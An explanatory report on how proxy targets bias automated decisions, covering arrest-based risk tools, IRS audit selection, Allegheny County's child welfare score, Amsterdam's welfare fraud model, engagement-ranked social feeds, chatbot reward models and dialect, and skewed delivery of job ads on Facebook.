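In these data, white offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested, by a wide margin for robbery and assault. The usual assumption is the opposite, that arrests exaggerate offending by Black people.

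Much of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in the Nashville area, where 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

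At these rates, if one person in Memphis and another in Nashville each go on to commit one simple assault, the person in Nashville is about twice as likely to count as a reoffender. An instrument trained on arrests from both cities would treat this difference in arrest rates as a difference in dangerousness. The same problem arises when arrest rates differ between types of offence. Only about a quarter of reported rapes lead to an arrest, so Fogliato and colleagues warn that such instruments can severely underestimate the risk that sex offenders will offend again.

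They offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. In either case, the lower rate hardly benefits Black communities, since most victims of Black offenders are Black and more of the crimes against them go unsolved.

The data include only crimes that police knew about and chose to report to the FBI, and some of the people arrested will have been innocent. When the researchers used regressions to isolate the effect of the offender's race, the size and direction of that effect changed with the mix of incidents, so developers cannot correct arrest data for race with a single adjustment. Arrests probably overstate Black people's share of drug offending, but in these 16 states they understated Black people's share of known robberies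 and assaults.

### Tax audits and the choice of what to look for

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits about one individual return in 190 to find people who have reported too little tax. It does not record anyone's race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits.

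"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" estimates each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. Because such estimates can distort the measured gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers, the paper calculates the gap in two ways. One method weights each taxpayer by that probability, and the other fits a regression line of audits against it. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and found that the first method understates the gap and the second overstates it. The true figure should therefore lie between the two estimates, with the IRS auditing Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

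Most of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so the government pays claimants any amount that exceeds the tax they owe. The IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim, but this explains only about a fifth of the overall gap. At least 70% arises because the IRS audits Black claimants more often than other claimants. On the lower estimate, it audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of the others. The difference was largest among unmarried men who claimed dependents, at more than four percentage points.

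An automated system called the Dependent Database selects about three-quarters of the audited claimants. Race is not an input, so Elzayn and colleagues rule out disparate treatment as the likely cause. According to public documents, the system is designed to find people who claim refundable credits they are not entitled to, rather than all unreported tax.

To test whether this choice mattered, the researchers needed to know what audits would have found on returns that the system did not select. They used nearly 72,000 returns from the random audits that the IRS conducts, almost line by line, to measure how much tax goes unreported. They ranked the returns that claimed the credit in four ways and simulated auditing the top 1.45% of each ranking, the share of claimants that the IRS actually audits. Two of the rankings use the actual amounts from the audit results, which no tax authority has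 in advance. The other two use a model's predictions.

| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average unreported tax per audit | Audited returns with unreported business income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 27% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 31% |
| Actual unreported tax of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 86% |
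| Predicted unreported tax of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 84% |

Changing the target reverses the gap. The largest sums are missing from the returns of business owners who hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and who are disproportionately not Black. An overclaimed credit can never exceed the maximum credit, and it often involves a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. Such errors appeared on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. One likely reason is that the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help to support that child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

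The reversal in the table depends on counting every kind of unreported tax, so it is not an argument for predicting dollars instead of the chance of an error. The researchers tested that choice separately by training models to predict whether an audit would find an error of at least $100. Among models of credit overclaims, predicting dollars produced a larger gap against Black taxpayers than predicting the chance of an error did. Among models of all unreported tax, predicting dollars shifted audits away from Black taxpayers.

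The target accounts for only part of the gap. A perfect ranking by credit overclaims would produce a gap of 1.1 percentage points, compared with almost 2 in practice. Prediction errors probably explain part of the rest. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a child is related to the person claiming them, and the father's details were missing for 54% of the children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37% for other claimants. Valid claims by Black fathers are therefore harder to confirm.

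The agency's audit records are also misleading. The IRS conducts most audits of these claimants by post. If the taxpayer does not reply, it normally disallows the claim and counts the audit as having found an error. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, cites IRS research that found Black taxpayers less likely to reply. Because the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it may learn to select the kinds of people who do not answer letters. GAO did not measure the size of this effect.

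The IRS has reasons to pursue wrongly paid credits, which are a large and persistent problem. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that they made up 26.5% of credit payments in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. Credit audits are also cheap. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that auditing a claimant costs $23, or about $370 if the claimant has substantial business income. Targeting all unreported tax instead would multiply the cost of auditing claimants nearly tenfold, although the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. The IRS might have to audit fewer claimants, at least at first. But Congress does not require the IRS to put credits ahead of other unreported tax, so the agency can choose its target.

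The IRS has changed its practice since the findings appeared in January 2023. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA, reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the division that handles most audits of the credit started 86,521 of them in fiscal year 2024, down from 183,607 the year before. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and began work on two pilots. One tests a machine-learning replacement for the Dependent Database, and the other selects claimants by their business expenses, following the Stanford-led study. TIGTA criticised the agency for setting no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. The IRS thought it was too early to report whether the new model had narrowed the gap.

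Cutting audits of the credit reduces the number of Black taxpayers audited but does not necessarily change the ratio between the groups. The more expensive business audits also need staff, and the IRS has been losing employees. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as thousands of auditors and other employees left. In September 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) described audits as still falling overwhelmingly on those two groups.

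### Child welfare in Allegheny County

Unlike the IRS, which can audit a random sample to find out what it is missing, a child welfare agency cannot investigate families at random, and it never learns about much of the abuse it wants to prevent. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have consulted the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20 using county records about the family. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides them.

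The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is meant to find children at risk of serious harm. Its developers, led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had no complete record of harm, so they trained the first version on two events that the county does record. One model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if staff did not investigate. The other predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years if staff did investigate. The county dropped the first target in 2018 and kept the second.

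In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks objects that both targets, a new report and removal, measure other people's decisions about a family. A new report depends on someone such as a neighbour or teacher making it, and people in the county reported Black and biracial families three and a half times as often as white ones. Removal depends on decisions by the agency and the courts. The data also cover poor families more fully, because the county's files don't include therapy or drug treatment that families pay for privately. The score may also create a feedback loop, because a high score can prompt an investigation that ends in removal, which then counts as a correct prediction.

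*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of staff decisions with what the score alone would have decided. The score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, while the staff's decisions produced a gap of 9 points. County officials called the comparison hypothetical, because the tool was never meant to decide alone.

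The county commissioned an evaluation from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) at Stanford University, which found that staff became somewhat better at identifying children who needed further help after the tool was introduced. The gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case also narrowed. These results are consistent with the finding by Cheng and colleagues, because the evaluation compared staff using the tool with staff before they had it, not with the tool alone. But the evaluation judged whether children "needed further help" largely by what the agency did next, so it has the same weakness as the tool's target.

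The developers' better answer uses hospital records, which the agency does not control. In a 2020 study, they found that children with high scores went to hospital with injuries far more often than children with low scores, so the score evidently carries some information about harm. This difference does not show whether a given score means the same danger for Black and white children, which is what label bias would affect.

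The county was still using the tool in 2023, when the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities.

### Benefit fraud and Amsterdam's Smart Check

European welfare offices have used similar scores to look for fraud, often without checking them for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

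Amsterdam's welfare department built a model called Smart Check to screen new applications, aiming to catch wrongful claims while protecting applicants' rights. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model had 15 inputs and was trained on historical data to recognise applications that required further investigation. Staff then examined the applications it flagged. The target was therefore a record of the department's past work. If staff had been quicker to suspect some groups, or had looked harder at their paperwork, the model could learn to rate those groups as higher risk.

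Amsterdam consulted outsiders, left sensitive characteristics out of its welfare model's inputs and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, but tests still showed bias. According to a commentator's summary, The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the model at first unfairly targeted migrants and men. The city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others, and then tried the revised model on real applications. The later results were biased against Dutch nationals and women.

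Guo and Geiger (2025) investigated the project for MIT Technology Review, with Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. The city gave them several versions of the model, along with data on how it had scored real applicants. A summary of their investigation confirms that bias against women was among the problems in the live pilot.

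Reweighting changes how much each past case counts, but it does not change the target. It can even out results across the groups that developers check, in the data they have, without making the records a better measure of wrongful claims. Results that are even for past applicants may also be uneven for new ones. The published accounts do not establish which of these weaknesses caused the reversal in Amsterdam. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective, and scrapped it.

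## Clicks and ratings as targets: recommendation feeds and language models

Social media companies record behaviour in order to predict it, whereas hospitals and tax authorities keep records for other purposes and only later use them as targets. The companies log clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, known together as engagement, and use models trained on those logs to decide what each user sees next. The logs are an accurate record of what people did, but people sometimes click on things they would rather not see, and they tend to favour people like themselves when they choose quickly.

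### Turning predictions into a ranking

When a user opens a feed, the system collects candidate posts and predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each post. It multiplies each probability by a weight, sums the results for each post, and ranks the posts from highest total to lowest.

Companies rarely publish the weights. Twitter, now called X, released part of its code in March 2023, and Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found some weights in an accompanying document. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* quotes his interpretation that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply 27 retweets. The table applies those two weights to three invented posts and adds an invented weight of 10 for clicking on a post and reading for at least two minutes.

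| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a click and two minutes' reading | Score | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A politician insults the user's party | 2% | 6% | 2% | 0.01 + 1.62 + 0.20 = 1.83 | 0.27 |
| A friend's holiday photos | 40% | 2% | 2% | 0.20 + 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.94 | 0.42 |
| A long article on school funding | 10% | 1% | 6% | 0.05 + 0.27 + 0.60 = 0.92 | 0.66 |

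The insulting post ranks first, although the user hardly ever likes such posts. If a reply counted no more than a retweet, the order would reverse even though the predictions stayed the same. The company therefore sets the target partly by training models and partly by choosing the weights.

X released its feed code again in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X's documentation still defines a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

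### Predicting clicks while hoping for preferences

A company that wants only engagement can use clicks as its target, just as an insurer that only wants to forecast its bills can use total cost. A company that wants satisfied users has a harder task, because it must infer their preferences, which are mental states, from their behaviour. Kleinberg et al. (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that recommendation systems predict clicks while their designers hope to learn preferences.

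Their example is a "smart pantry" that restocks a kitchen based on what its owner eats. The owner likes Doritos but has little self-control, and so buys only a few small bags. The pantry detects that every bag gets eaten and orders bigger ones. Its predictions are excellent, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. More data would improve its predictions of what the owner will eat but would not reveal what they would like to eat. To infer the latter, the designer needs a theory of how appetite and intention produce behaviour, much as a submarine commander needs physics to turn sonar echoes into distances.

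The Doritos owner lacks self-control, but psychologists have also studied choices that people make with hardly any thought. These automatic choices usually serve people well in familiar situations, but they leave more room for prejudice, because stereotypes and gut reactions work fast and a person who stops to think can overrule them. Kleinberg et al. note that people are more likely to favour their own group when they act automatically. Someone may unthinkingly scroll past a friend's post because of the name above it, and the log will record only a lack of interest in the post.

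### Rushed choices in the laboratory

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, turned this idea into a model and tested it. In the model, a post has a value u to the user. The variable g is 1 if the post comes from someone outside the user's own group, such as a person of another race, and 0 otherwise. Then

chance of a click = 1 / (1 + exp(−u × (1 − b × g)))

where b is the user's bias, which is larger when the user chooses quickly. For a post from the user's own group, b drops out and the click depends only on value. For an out-group post that the user would enjoy, b lowers the chance of a click. (The formula makes sense only for posts with a positive value, since a negative u would turn the penalty into a bonus.)

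Suppose an own-group post is worth 1.0 to the user and an out-group post is worth 1.5. With a bias of 0.1 against the out-group, the out-group post counts as 1.35 and still ranks first. With a bias of 0.4, it counts as 0.9 and ranks below the own-group post, even though the user values it more. Clicks are then a target with label bias, because they understate the value of out-group posts only.

Ranking can enlarge the bias. Suppose users click on 18% of own-group posts and 17% of otherwise identical out-group posts. The difference would be hard to notice in individual clicks, but a system that sorts by predicted click rate puts every own-group post above every out-group post. It also pools data from many users, so people with no bias can receive a ranking shaped by those who are biased.

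To test whether haste matters, Agan and colleagues asked people to choose four films from a set of 42, each recommended by a stranger. They randomly assigned the strangers names that suggest a race and gender. They gave some participants 15 minutes and told them this was plenty. Others got five minutes, were told this was not much, and watched a clock count down in milliseconds.

The first experiment had 981 participants. Those with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with a rate of 17.8% for other recommenders. That difference is only marginally distinguishable from chance. Among rushed participants, the difference was 3.1 points.

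A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not repeat the pattern. The preference for own-group recommenders was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it, and neither was statistically significant.

The researchers then trained one ranking model on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and tested both on held-out participants. In the first experiment, the model trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others, compared with about one place for the model trained on unrushed choices. In the second, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9 places. Agan and colleagues take the second result as a sign that a ranking can reveal bias too faint to detect in the choices. But a model can also turn a chance difference in its training data into a consistent ranking, so the second experiment is better evidence that ranking magnifies small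 differences than that the participants were prejudiced.

### Friends' posts on Facebook

Facebook offered a test outside the laboratory because it ran two rankings that learn from different kinds of choice. News Feed ordered posts from existing friends, which people scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggested new friends, and people think harder before adding someone. In a survey of 300 users, respondents reported more deliberation over friend suggestions than over posts on all nine measures, including effort, care and time taken.

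Interviewers asked US Facebook users to share their screens on Zoom and noted the first 60 posts in News Feed and, for some users, the first 60 friend suggestions. They recorded the apparent race of each person who appeared. Users rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post from 1 to 7. The researchers repeated the audit in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims instead of racial groups. The table shows how many places higher each system ranked people from the user's own group, after allowing for the user's ratings.

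| | Participants | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 662 for News Feed, 436 for friend suggestions | 1.19 places | No detectable difference; the data rule out more than 0.19 |
| India | 200 | 1.11 places | About 0.2 places; the data do not rule out 0.8 |

In the US, a gap of just one place or so in 60 was enough to rank own-group posts from the quarter that users least wanted to see above out-group posts from the next quarter. This comparison also shows that News Feed only loosely followed what users said they wanted.

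The users themselves gave almost equal ratings to posts from their own group and from other groups. They are unlikely to have hidden a prejudice from the interviewers, who had not told them that the study concerned race. The researchers asked 50 of them what its purpose was, and none guessed. Posts from relatives do not explain the gap either, since it remained among posts from people outside the family.

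Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Users could have closer friendships within their own group, and Facebook could have ranked those friends higher after recording more messages and visits between them. A rating of one post would not fully capture that closeness. The comparison between the two systems is also imperfect, because the researchers asked users how much they wanted to see a post, but how well they knew a suggested friend. The Indian sample was too small to establish that the two systems differed. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the audits do not isolate automatic choice as cleanly as the laboratory does. The US audit is good evidence that News Feed ranked out-group friends lower than users' stated interest warranted, but weaker evidence that haste was the reason.

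The bias may then compound as users choose from a list that already favours their own group. For 104 of the US participants, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on. Friends from their own group wrote 44.7% of the ten posts these users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten News Feed showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had responded to.

Of the feed studies described here, only these audits measure a disadvantage by race or religion. White and Black users each saw less of their friends of the other race, but the effects of this penalty need not be equal. At a mostly white university, a Black student's posts may rank lower in most of their friends' feeds, while a white classmate's posts rank lower in only a few.

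### Anger on Twitter, X and Bluesky

Other researchers have asked whether engagement ranking makes political life more hostile. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's feed, which then predicted ten types of engagement. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the feed would have shown each of 806 US users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

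Compared with recent tweets from accounts the same user had chosen to follow, the engagement feed's tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24 each. They also made users feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Because the baseline came from accounts each user already followed, the differences cannot be explained by people choosing to follow angry accounts.

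Users liked the engagement feed's tweets slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). The gap between behaviour and preference therefore mainly concerned political tweets. Milli and colleagues recruited participants through an online work platform, and their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and tradition. They compared the answers with the values expressed in two feeds, one from accounts the user followed and one chosen by X's algorithm. Posts from followed accounts tended to match the user's values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that clashed with them. The study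 suggests that replies are part of the reason.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers who studied X's feed say that people mostly respond by liking posts and engage with plenty that fit their values, but when they write a reply, it is often to object. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* describes the cause more broadly, as people engaging more with content they disagree with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), yet the algorithm appeared to learn most from them. The user in the worked ranking who argues with a politician's insult would then see more insults.

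The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more often to the posts they reply to, though Epstein told 404 Media that X may also carry more right-wing content. The study was observational, so it cannot determine which explanation is correct.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that predicting replies had been the largest cause of such "ragebait". He said that the company had since multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for posts from friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If Bier is right, changing the weight achieved a reduction that more accurate predictions could not have.

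Researchers who audit a company's feed have to infer what its algorithm does, but William Brady and colleagues wrote their own algorithms for Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 US users to these algorithms for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that an engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party.

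A third feed reduced the influence of extreme users, mainly by lowering the rank of posts that were likely toxic or came from very frequent posters. Its users saw less outrage, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. This is the strongest evidence that engagement ranking itself causes the increase in hostile content, although Bluesky's users lean left and may not react like users of larger networks.

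The feeds in these three studies serve users badly and may damage public debate, which is a different harm from treating a racial or religious group worse.

All of these studies largely treat what people post as fixed. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a feed promotes posts that get replies, people who want an audience will write posts that provoke replies, and a reply becomes an even poorer sign that readers valued the post. Milli and colleagues point out that their audit would miss this effect. Angrier posts would also appear in the chronological list, so the difference between the two lists would understate the algorithm's influence. The Bluesky experiment found no significant change in what participants posted, but it changed the feeds they read and gave them little reason to write differently for their own readers.

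### Ranking by what users say they want

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly twenty tweets for each user by whether the user had said they wanted to see similar tweets, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement feed.

But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So people were asking for politics they agreed with, including attacks on their opponents.

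On Facebook, ranking by stated preference would have reduced the advantage of own-group posts, because users said they valued friends of every race or religion about equally. In politics, people seem to prefer their own side even on reflection. Asking users what they want therefore corrects only biases they would disown, and an openly prejudiced user's feed would still reflect the prejudice. Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per user to rank, half of them selected for engagement, so a larger pool might have included civil posts from opponents that users would welcome. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the list became much less hostile without showing users more from their own side.

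*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set how much weight their feed gives to each general value, instead of asking them about single posts. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected their choices and differed substantially from their existing engagement feeds. Epstein warned that such feeds could become echo chambers too.

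Surveys cover very few posts, so a platform still has to use behaviour to rank the rest. In 2021, Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt proposed treating this as a measurement problem. Their model assumes that each post either has value for the user or does not, and that nobody observes this directly. It treats each kind of behaviour as evidence of value and estimates how strong that evidence is using a more explicit signal, such as a click on a button asking to see fewer posts like it.

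Suppose a user values half the posts they see. They like 10% of the posts they value and 1% of the rest, but reply to 2% of the posts they value and 4% of the rest. After a like, the chance that the user values the post rises from 50% to 91% (0.10 ÷ 0.11). After a reply, it falls to 33% (0.02 ÷ 0.06). A conventional feed gives replies a large positive weight, but this model would count a reply from this user as evidence that they don't value the post. However, the result depends on the button that provides the explicit signal. If people press it more readily on posts by one racial group, the model will estimate a lower value for those posts.

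Agan and colleagues suggest a correction specifically for automatic bias. A platform would survey a small sample of users, find which kinds of post they click on less than their stated preferences would predict, and add the predicted shortfall back to the scores of similar posts. It would not need to know anyone's race. Where surveys are scarce, the platform could compare a quick behaviour, such as pausing on a post, with a slower one, such as commenting, and use the difference to estimate the bias in both. This comparison works only if the slower behaviour is less biased, and Agan and colleagues have not tested either correction on a working feed.

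### Human ratings as a target for language models

In a common method for training chatbots, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The raters' choices are a proxy target for helpfulness and safety. They could reflect the raters' prejudices, and the reward model can also inaccurately score language that is rare in its training data.

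Mire, Aysola and colleagues (*Rejected Dialects*, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and answers into the dialect using rules checked by speakers. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

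In one case, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a PIN when the question was in mainstream English, but lower when the same question was in dialect.

The models predicted the same target less accurately in one dialect. This drop in accuracy is not itself label bias, because the test kept the original verdict on which answer was better. Mire and colleagues suggest that the drop is partly due to how rarely the dialect appears in the data used to train reward models.

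Mire and colleagues also checked whether the models scored the dialect itself lower. With the translated answers, every model scored mainstream English higher, often much higher, even when the prompt was in the dialect. With 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher and nine scored the dialect higher. The human texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, unlike what reward models normally score, while the rules used to translate the answers can produce unnatural sentences. Not every speaker would want a chatbot to answer in the dialect. In a study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy.

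A newer test also found no uniform penalty. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in both varieties of English, with the same correct answer for both versions. Eight of the ten showed a statistically significant preference, but which variety they preferred varied with the subject. On average, the models favoured standard English for problems about algorithms and the dialect for logic and planning, and the effects were small. Dialect appears to make these scores less reliable in ways that are hard to predict, so a developer could not correct them by adding a fixed bonus.

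Bias can also depend on whom the prompt mentions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Demir, Shen and colleagues examined what happens when a language model learns from such models' scores in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026). They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race (Black or white) or gender, and picked out the pairs in which the difference should not affect the answer. A widely available reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

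Bias in a reward model does harm when it changes how answers to the same prompt rank against each other. If the reward model scores a warm tone higher in answers about women and a direct list higher in answers about men, the language model learns to treat women and men differently. Raising the score of every answer to one prompt by the same amount would do no harm, because the training method compares each answer only with other answers to that prompt.

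Demir and colleagues trained a small model on conversations that did not refer to people, then applied standard reinforcement learning. Its answers became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew. It ended with a larger gap in yes-or-no decisions about people than any version trained with a correction.

The most successful correction swapped the words for race or gender in one answer of each pair, so that the reward model could score both answers under the same prompt, and penalised any remaining difference between the scores. Three other language models rated the resulting answers the most even-handed, and there was little loss of helpfulness. All four corrections tested slowed the growth of the bias, but none restored the consistency the model had before it learned from the scores.

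## Predicted clicks and auctions: who gets shown an advertisement

Social media companies and search engines make most of their money from advertisements, and they also use predicted clicks to help decide who sees each one. An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, for example every adult within fifteen miles of a city. Each time the platform has a space to fill, it runs an auction to decide which ad to show. Ads for jobs, homes and loans go through the same auctions as ads for running shoes. The result is often delivery skew, which means that the people shown an ad differ as a group from the people eligible to see it. For example, a job ad that the employer wants everybody to see can be shown mostly to men.

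### One auction, step by step

When someone opens Facebook or Instagram, their owner, Meta, compares all the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula it uses to score each one:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to take that action, and the quality score rates the ad's image and text. The ad with the highest total value gets the space. Most advertisers just set a budget. Meta's software then bids for individual users on their behalf, and Meta doesn't tell them how much it bid for each user.

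In the invented example below, an employer advertises a software job and bids $2 a click for everyone.

| User | Bid | Estimated click rate | Quality score | Job ad's total value | Best rival's total value | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | $2 | 3% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | Job ad |
| Beth, whom the model expects to click less | $2 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | Rival |
| Carol, whom other advertisers will pay more to reach | $2 | 3% | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 | Rival |

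Adam sees the job ad and the two women don't, although the employer bid the same for all three. Each auction has only one winner, so a difference of one percentage point in the predicted click rate was enough to keep the ad from Beth. Over thousands of auctions the rival ads vary, so the job ad would be shown to some women and not to some men. To make up the difference in predicted click rates, the employer would have had to bid $2.50 for Beth and about $2.33 for Carol.

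### Relevance, price and real differences in clicking

Beth is not shown the ad because the platform predicts that it is less relevant to her. The platform bases this prediction on how people have responded to ads in the past, and it may have learned a stereotype. If women click on this ad as often as men do, the prediction is wrong and a better model would remove the skew.

But the prediction may be right. Women may really click on this ad 2% of the time and men 3%. With those base rates, even a perfect model would favour men. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, point out that equal delivery would then get the advertiser fewer clicks. But a click is a proxy target for the employer's goal of hiring someone good, and a group that clicks less often may contain just as many people who would do the job well.

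Carol's case is different because her predicted click rate is the same as Adam's. She misses the ad because other advertisers value her more highly. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found evidence of this kind of competition in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), which tested an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries. The ad was meant to be gender-neutral, but over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click, so a lack of interest among women is a poor explanation for the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that women cost more to reach because other advertisers compete harder for them. An ad system designed to get the most views for the money will therefore show the ad to more men.

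Rules that look neutral can make this worse. Google gives non-profit organisations free advertising but, according to Corpus and Koenecke, caps their bids at $2 a click, so a charity using this advertising could reach Adam but not Carol.

### Paired advertisements

An advertiser who sees that 70% of an ad's audience was male can't tell which cause produced the imbalance, or whether more men than women happened to be online. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and their co-authors addressed part of this problem in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019) by running ads on Facebook at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and varying only the content. Rival advertisers and the habits of men and women online should then affect all the ads about equally, so any remaining difference in audience must come from how the platform treats the content.

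The audience for bodybuilding ads was over 80% male. Among the job ads, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for jobs in the lumber industry, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

The researchers tested whether users had caused these differences, for example because men clicked on the first few lumber ads and the system adjusted. They made the images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. Facebook still sent the ads with stereotypically male images to more men. Since users couldn't see the pictures, Facebook's software must have classified them and predicted who would like them.

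Facebook had by then begun to restrict what advertisers could do. ProPublica reported in 2016 that housing advertisers could exclude African Americans from their audience, and a year later that they still could. In March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit by civil rights groups, agreeing to set up a separate portal for housing, job and credit ads with fewer targeting options. It also said its algorithm would no longer consider gender or race when deciding who saw these ads. Researchers at Northeastern University and Upturn, a US civil rights organisation, then tested the new system with ProPublica and found that delivery was still biased. The system could still use proxy features, which are other characteristics that correlated with race or gender. The way Facebook interpreted the image and text of an ad for a janitor's job affected how many women saw it.

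Lumber and cashier jobs require different skills and experience, which could explain why their ads are shown to different people. In 2021 Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann therefore paired jobs that needed similar qualifications but had different workforces. One pair was delivering pizza for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and delivering groceries for Instacart, where more are women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men, while LinkedIn showed no such skew in the same test. Differences in qualifications can't account for Facebook's result, and LinkedIn's suggests that a large ad platform can avoid the skew.

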